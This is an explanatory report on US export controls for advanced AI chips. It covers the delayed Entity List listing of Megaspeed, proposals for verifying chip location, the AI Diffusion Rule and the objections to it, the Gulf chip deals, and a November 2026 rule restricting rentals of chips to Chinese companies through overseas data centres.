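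Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That October, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the company, in a letter his office released. More than a year later, BIS still had not listed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the War Department (formerly Defense), the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Lotz (2026) notes in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* that Commerce did not immediately respond.

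In principle, the Entity List committee needs only a majority to add a name, so this should not have been a long delay. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but Treasury, War and State would hold three of the five votes when Treasury takes part. Bessent did not say whether the committee had voted. Commerce chairs the committee and writes the rules that put its decisions into effect, so support from other departments may have little effect if Commerce is reluctant.

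BIS filed the listing ten days after Bessent spoke. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several of them with Megaspeed in their names. BIS had to name each one because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. The listing can stop future purchases but can't take back the hardware that Megaspeed already has.

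Companies besides Megaspeed also went unlisted. BIS had listed no one since October 2025, according to a news report that MEXC carried in June 2026. One of the report's sources said officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities but had not listed them. A former Commerce official blamed trade policy. Trade policy can also lead officials to loosen country-wide rules, as the reversals over the H20 and H200 showed. But a China-wide restriction stays in force unless officials change it, and it doesn't need a new decision for each buyer. Under end-user controls, a company can keep buying chips until officials list it.

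### More inspectors and chips that report their location

More enforcement staff would help with either kind of control. For years BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which many of the alleged smuggling routes ran through. More officers could visit data centres and check whether the servers were still there. They would have to check carefully, because BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with replica servers that don't work. But extra investigators would not have shortened the wait over Megaspeed if the reluctance was at the top of Commerce.

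A cheaper way to check where chips are may be to time their responses to a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export. Under the leading proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves less, because a bad connection can also cause delay, and a missing response is mainly a reason to send an inspector.

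Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from IAPS researchers that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are very small compared with the value of the chips. Researchers at CSET found signals more cost-effective than physical inspections, and suggest using signals with a small number of inspections as a backup.

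Location checks suit country-wide rules much better than end-user lists. They can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not who is using it, or which of two companies in the same Chinese city has it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying the user and the use as separate problems that need their own methods. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed chips that work fully only with a digital licence that has to be renewed. This would be more useful for end-user control, because officials who discovered a bad buyer after the sale could refuse the renewal, but customers would have to accept that someone else could disable their computers.

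The more modest Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of the most advanced chips to have a way of verifying the chips' location and to report credible evidence of diversion. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a provision that stops Commerce from using the bill to require kill switches. As drafted, companies could comply through inspections, signals or signed statements, though signed statements would add little because a smuggler could sign a false one.

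Lawmakers cleared the bill for a full House vote in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip measures being considered for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia's commercial worry is more credible than the technical objection. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location to an American system, and some could eventually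 turn to Huawei. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill would do more harm than good.

### What allies can match

American chip rules depend on foreign companies that make the chips and on others that supply the chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese controls on those machines fit neither side of the American debate. Since September 2023, the Dutch company ASML has needed a licence to ship certain advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, anywhere outside the European Union. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July 2023. Japanese exporters can use simplified licences for 42 friendly countries and territories, but need individual ones for China.

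Neither government singled out China in its rule or published a list of banned chip factories. Officials choose between buyers when they review licence applications, so they can approve a machine for a Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips and refuse it to one that supplies Huawei. Because these reviews happen largely out of public view, outsiders can't easily tell how strict the officials are.

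Copying the Entity List would be harder for the Dutch. European Union law lets governments block exports of unlisted goods bound for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, but they need evidence about the particular use. The EU can also blacklist companies through sanctions, as it has done with Chinese suppliers to Russia's military, but all 27 members have to agree. Taiwan has more freedom, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its own list of restricted buyers, six years after BIS listed Huawei. If Taiwan had listed Huawei earlier, that would not by itself have stopped TSMC from filling Sophgo's orders, because Sophgo would not have been on the list.

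## How the rules should treat third countries

Most countries are neither close American allies nor under an arms embargo, and Chinese companies can use chips there that they could not import into China. The Biden administration tried to limit how many chips each of these countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped that plan before it took effect and negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. In November 2026 the administration began to control what data centres abroad do with their chips.

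### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips with few restrictions. In the bottom tier were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a cap on its imports from 2025 to 2027. The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, that is:

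790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap.

Large cloud companies could avoid the caps by becoming approved operators. A company based in the top tier needed only one approval to build data centres across the middle tier, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. A company based in the middle tier had to apply separately for each country, and could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a country over two years.

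Small orders did not need a licence or count towards the cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify that it would follow the rule's terms and tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it reached the limit, according to JD Supra. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) needed advance notice. Biden officials expected most orders from universities and hospitals to qualify.

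According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025.

### Who objected, and what they wanted instead

The middle tier contained many countries that considered themselves American allies. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 were not, although goods move freely between them. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested on the day the White House announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister also objected. Israel and India were in the middle tier too, despite their defence ties with Washington. India's government was then securing about 18,700 processors, mostly H100s, for a national AI programme, so the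 country could plausibly have reached the limit of 50,000 over three years.

Nvidia, which would have lost sales under any cap, called the rule a regulatory morass and argued that it would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted that it would push much of the world towards Chinese technology. Oracle had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which the 7% limit could have restricted.

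In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to remove the numerical caps but keep the security requirements for data centres, rather than repeal the whole rule. Microsoft could expect to become an approved operator, and Smith said it was spending more than half of its $80 billion data-centre budget in the United States. Strict security rules would have been less expensive for Microsoft than for a small local competitor.

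Supporters of the rule doubted that customers could turn to China soon. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued in a January 2025 analysis that Chinese companies made too few advanced chips to make up for restricted American supply, and that the United States therefore had time to demand better security in return for access. The estimates of Chinese production in late 2025 support Heim's short-term claim. They are weaker evidence of what Poland or India would do after ten years in the middle tier.

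Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told BIS in April 2025 that it supported the rule but wanted a tighter limit on order size. It estimated that 1,700 H100s, the existing limit, cost about $40 million, and it worried that smugglers could place many orders just below that. It also wanted countries with good security to get more chips through agreements with Washington. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and it gains if Chinese competitors have fewer of them.

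In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but sorting countries differently. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" would be in the top tier, and those that had failed to stop diversion would be in the middle. This would probably have moved Poland into the top tier. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI announced a large data centre two months later, is harder to place.

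The Carnegie Endowment also argued for keeping the tiers but revising them. A clear advantage of a published formula over negotiation is that a government knows what it will get and what it must do to get more. The Biden administration gave up some of that advantage by never properly explaining why its tiers treated Portugal as less trustworthy than Spain.

### Negotiating with the Gulf

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that BIS promised a replacement only "in the future". Officials complained that the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

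President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day with a group of technology executives. Since 2023, the US had required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in Saudi Arabia or the UAE, so Trump could offer both countries more access without writing a new rule. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies building there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres.

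The approvals came more slowly and were much smaller. In September 2025, Microsoft received licences to send the UAE chips equivalent to about 60,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so G42's approval alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the whole UAE, though G42 could have applied to become an approved operator under that rule.

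Members of Congress worried that China would get the chips or access to them. G42 had used Huawei equipment until American officials pressed it to cut its Chinese ties, and it agreed to do so before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Other critics did not want some of the world's largest AI data centres to be in Gulf monarchies. Democrats also said there was a conflict of interest, because an Abu Dhabi fund with the same chairman as G42 had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a Trump family company. The White House denied any connection with the chip deal.

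Negotiation can produce conditions that suit a particular buyer, such as the removal of Huawei equipment from G42. But outsiders can't see most of the terms, and a deal with Abu Dhabi doesn't cover Malaysia. After BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule, most countries had neither a cap nor a deal. In the 18 months before a replacement rule appeared, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

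### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters rule into its own worldwide licence requirement, so exporters had good reason to ask whether the headquarters rule still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, but did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

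A Chinese company was still free to rent as many chips as it could afford. BIS had long defined an export as sending something abroad, whether a machine or software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a foreign customer who used a program on an American company's server, without being able to download it, had not received an export. The same reasoning applied to a customer in Shenzhen using processors in Johor.

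Researchers had been proposing ways to screen these customers for several years. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a system modeled on banking. Cloud companies would check the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government, which could tell the companies to refuse them service. Unlike a chip ban, this would allow a customer to be cut off after the chips are installed. But a shell company can pass an identity check, as it can in banking. BIS proposed identity checks for the foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024, but the Biden administration never finished the rule, and it would not have covered foreign cloud companies.

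### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to BIS itself. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of ties to a former executive of Megaspeed.

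The rule leaves the old definition of an export mostly unchanged. It controls rentals by requiring a licence to sell the chips if the seller knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster explains that taking on such customers later also requires a licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers access through an intermediary.

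The Bureau of Industry and Security's new control covers data centres "wherever located", provided the chips are exported or change hands abroad. Chips installed in the United States are not exported, so the control does not cover Chinese customers who rent them. Some early news reports, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described the data centres as being in embargoed countries.

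The new rule's threshold of about 760 H100s and the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption of 1,700 H100s limit different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the new rule is about twice as strict. The exemption let one buyer import up to 1,700 chips each year, whoever its customers were. The new threshold applies only to the computing power that a data centre supplies to companies from embargoed countries, whatever the data centre's total size. A data centre with 50,000 H100s can rent 500 to a Chinese company and stay under the threshold, but one with 800 would exceed it by renting them all to Chinese companies.

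DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. That would take five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips at a single site for useful work, though not enough to compete with the largest American developers. It could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres, but the rule would add their computing power together if they were networked to work as one. Renting this way would therefore be more useful for running models or for small experiments than for training one large model.

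The exemption for commercial recommender systems lets companies such as TikTok carry on their ordinary business without a licence. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same processors can train a language model, and a data centre's operator may have little idea whether a customer is doing that or running a recommender system.

Officials review rental applications under the new data-centre control case by case, but a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same chips. If officials approve many rentals, Chinese companies will have a reason to rent chips they might otherwise have bought.

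Data centres that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for those that already have all they need. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable", and data centres that relied on BIS's old position on cloud computing are likely to agree.

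The other main part of the rule covers whole countries. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These companies still need a licence under the data-centre control if they rent enough computing power to Chinese companies.

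The table compares the two rules for buyers that have no Chinese customers or owners.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company ordering 5,000 H100s | Licence, counted towards Poland's cap | No licence |
| Malaysian hospital group ordering 100 H100s | No licence | Licence |
| American cloud company building in Malaysia | No separate licence if BIS had approved the company | No licence if the exporter files reports |
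| Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia | No separate licence if BIS had approved the company | Licence |

The new rule is better aimed in one respect, because it no longer makes Poland get a licence over something that might happen in Malaysia. But it is harder on small buyers in the five countries, and it excludes companies by nationality rather than by how well they screen their customers. American officials can more easily punish a company headquartered in the United States. That is a reason to trust it more than an unknown local company, but not obviously more than a Japanese one that accepts the same inspections.

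### How governments and companies reacted

John Moolenaar, who had objected to the H20 sales in 2025, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, AsiaOne reports. Congress may go further, as the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would bring remote access under export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If it becomes law, BIS could control rentals directly instead of through the chips, and a future administration could not undo the change by rewriting a regulation.

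Nvidia, which had attacked the Diffusion Rule within hours of its release, declined to comment on its replacement. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the new rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List. She is very likely right, if officials enforce it. Listing Megaspeed stops Megaspeed from buying chips, but its Chinese customers can move to another data centre. The new rule also covers that data centre, provided someone identifies its customers.

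Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects Singapore's data centres to have to trace the direct and indirect owners of their clients, and describes a market with strict licensing for local companies and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing with American officials "trusted access" for the country's companies. Both Garekar and Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, report the government's statement that it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The home affairs ministry also said that American investigators did little to help with Singapore's own inquiries into server sales, despite repeated requests.

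Malaysia has the most to lose because it has attracted so much data-centre investment, nearly $100 billion since 2021 according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few days before the rule came out, its government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, and it later told them to comply with the rule. According to Park's South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026), Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the American restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres, and to affect Thailand and Indonesia too. If much of that demand came from Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy, Malaysia's loss would be a sign that the rule was working.

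The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, during a fragile trade truce. When asked about the dispute between the Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both positions were acceptable. Officials from both departments may help decide which Chinese rentals to approve, and they could easily disagree under the case-by-case standard.
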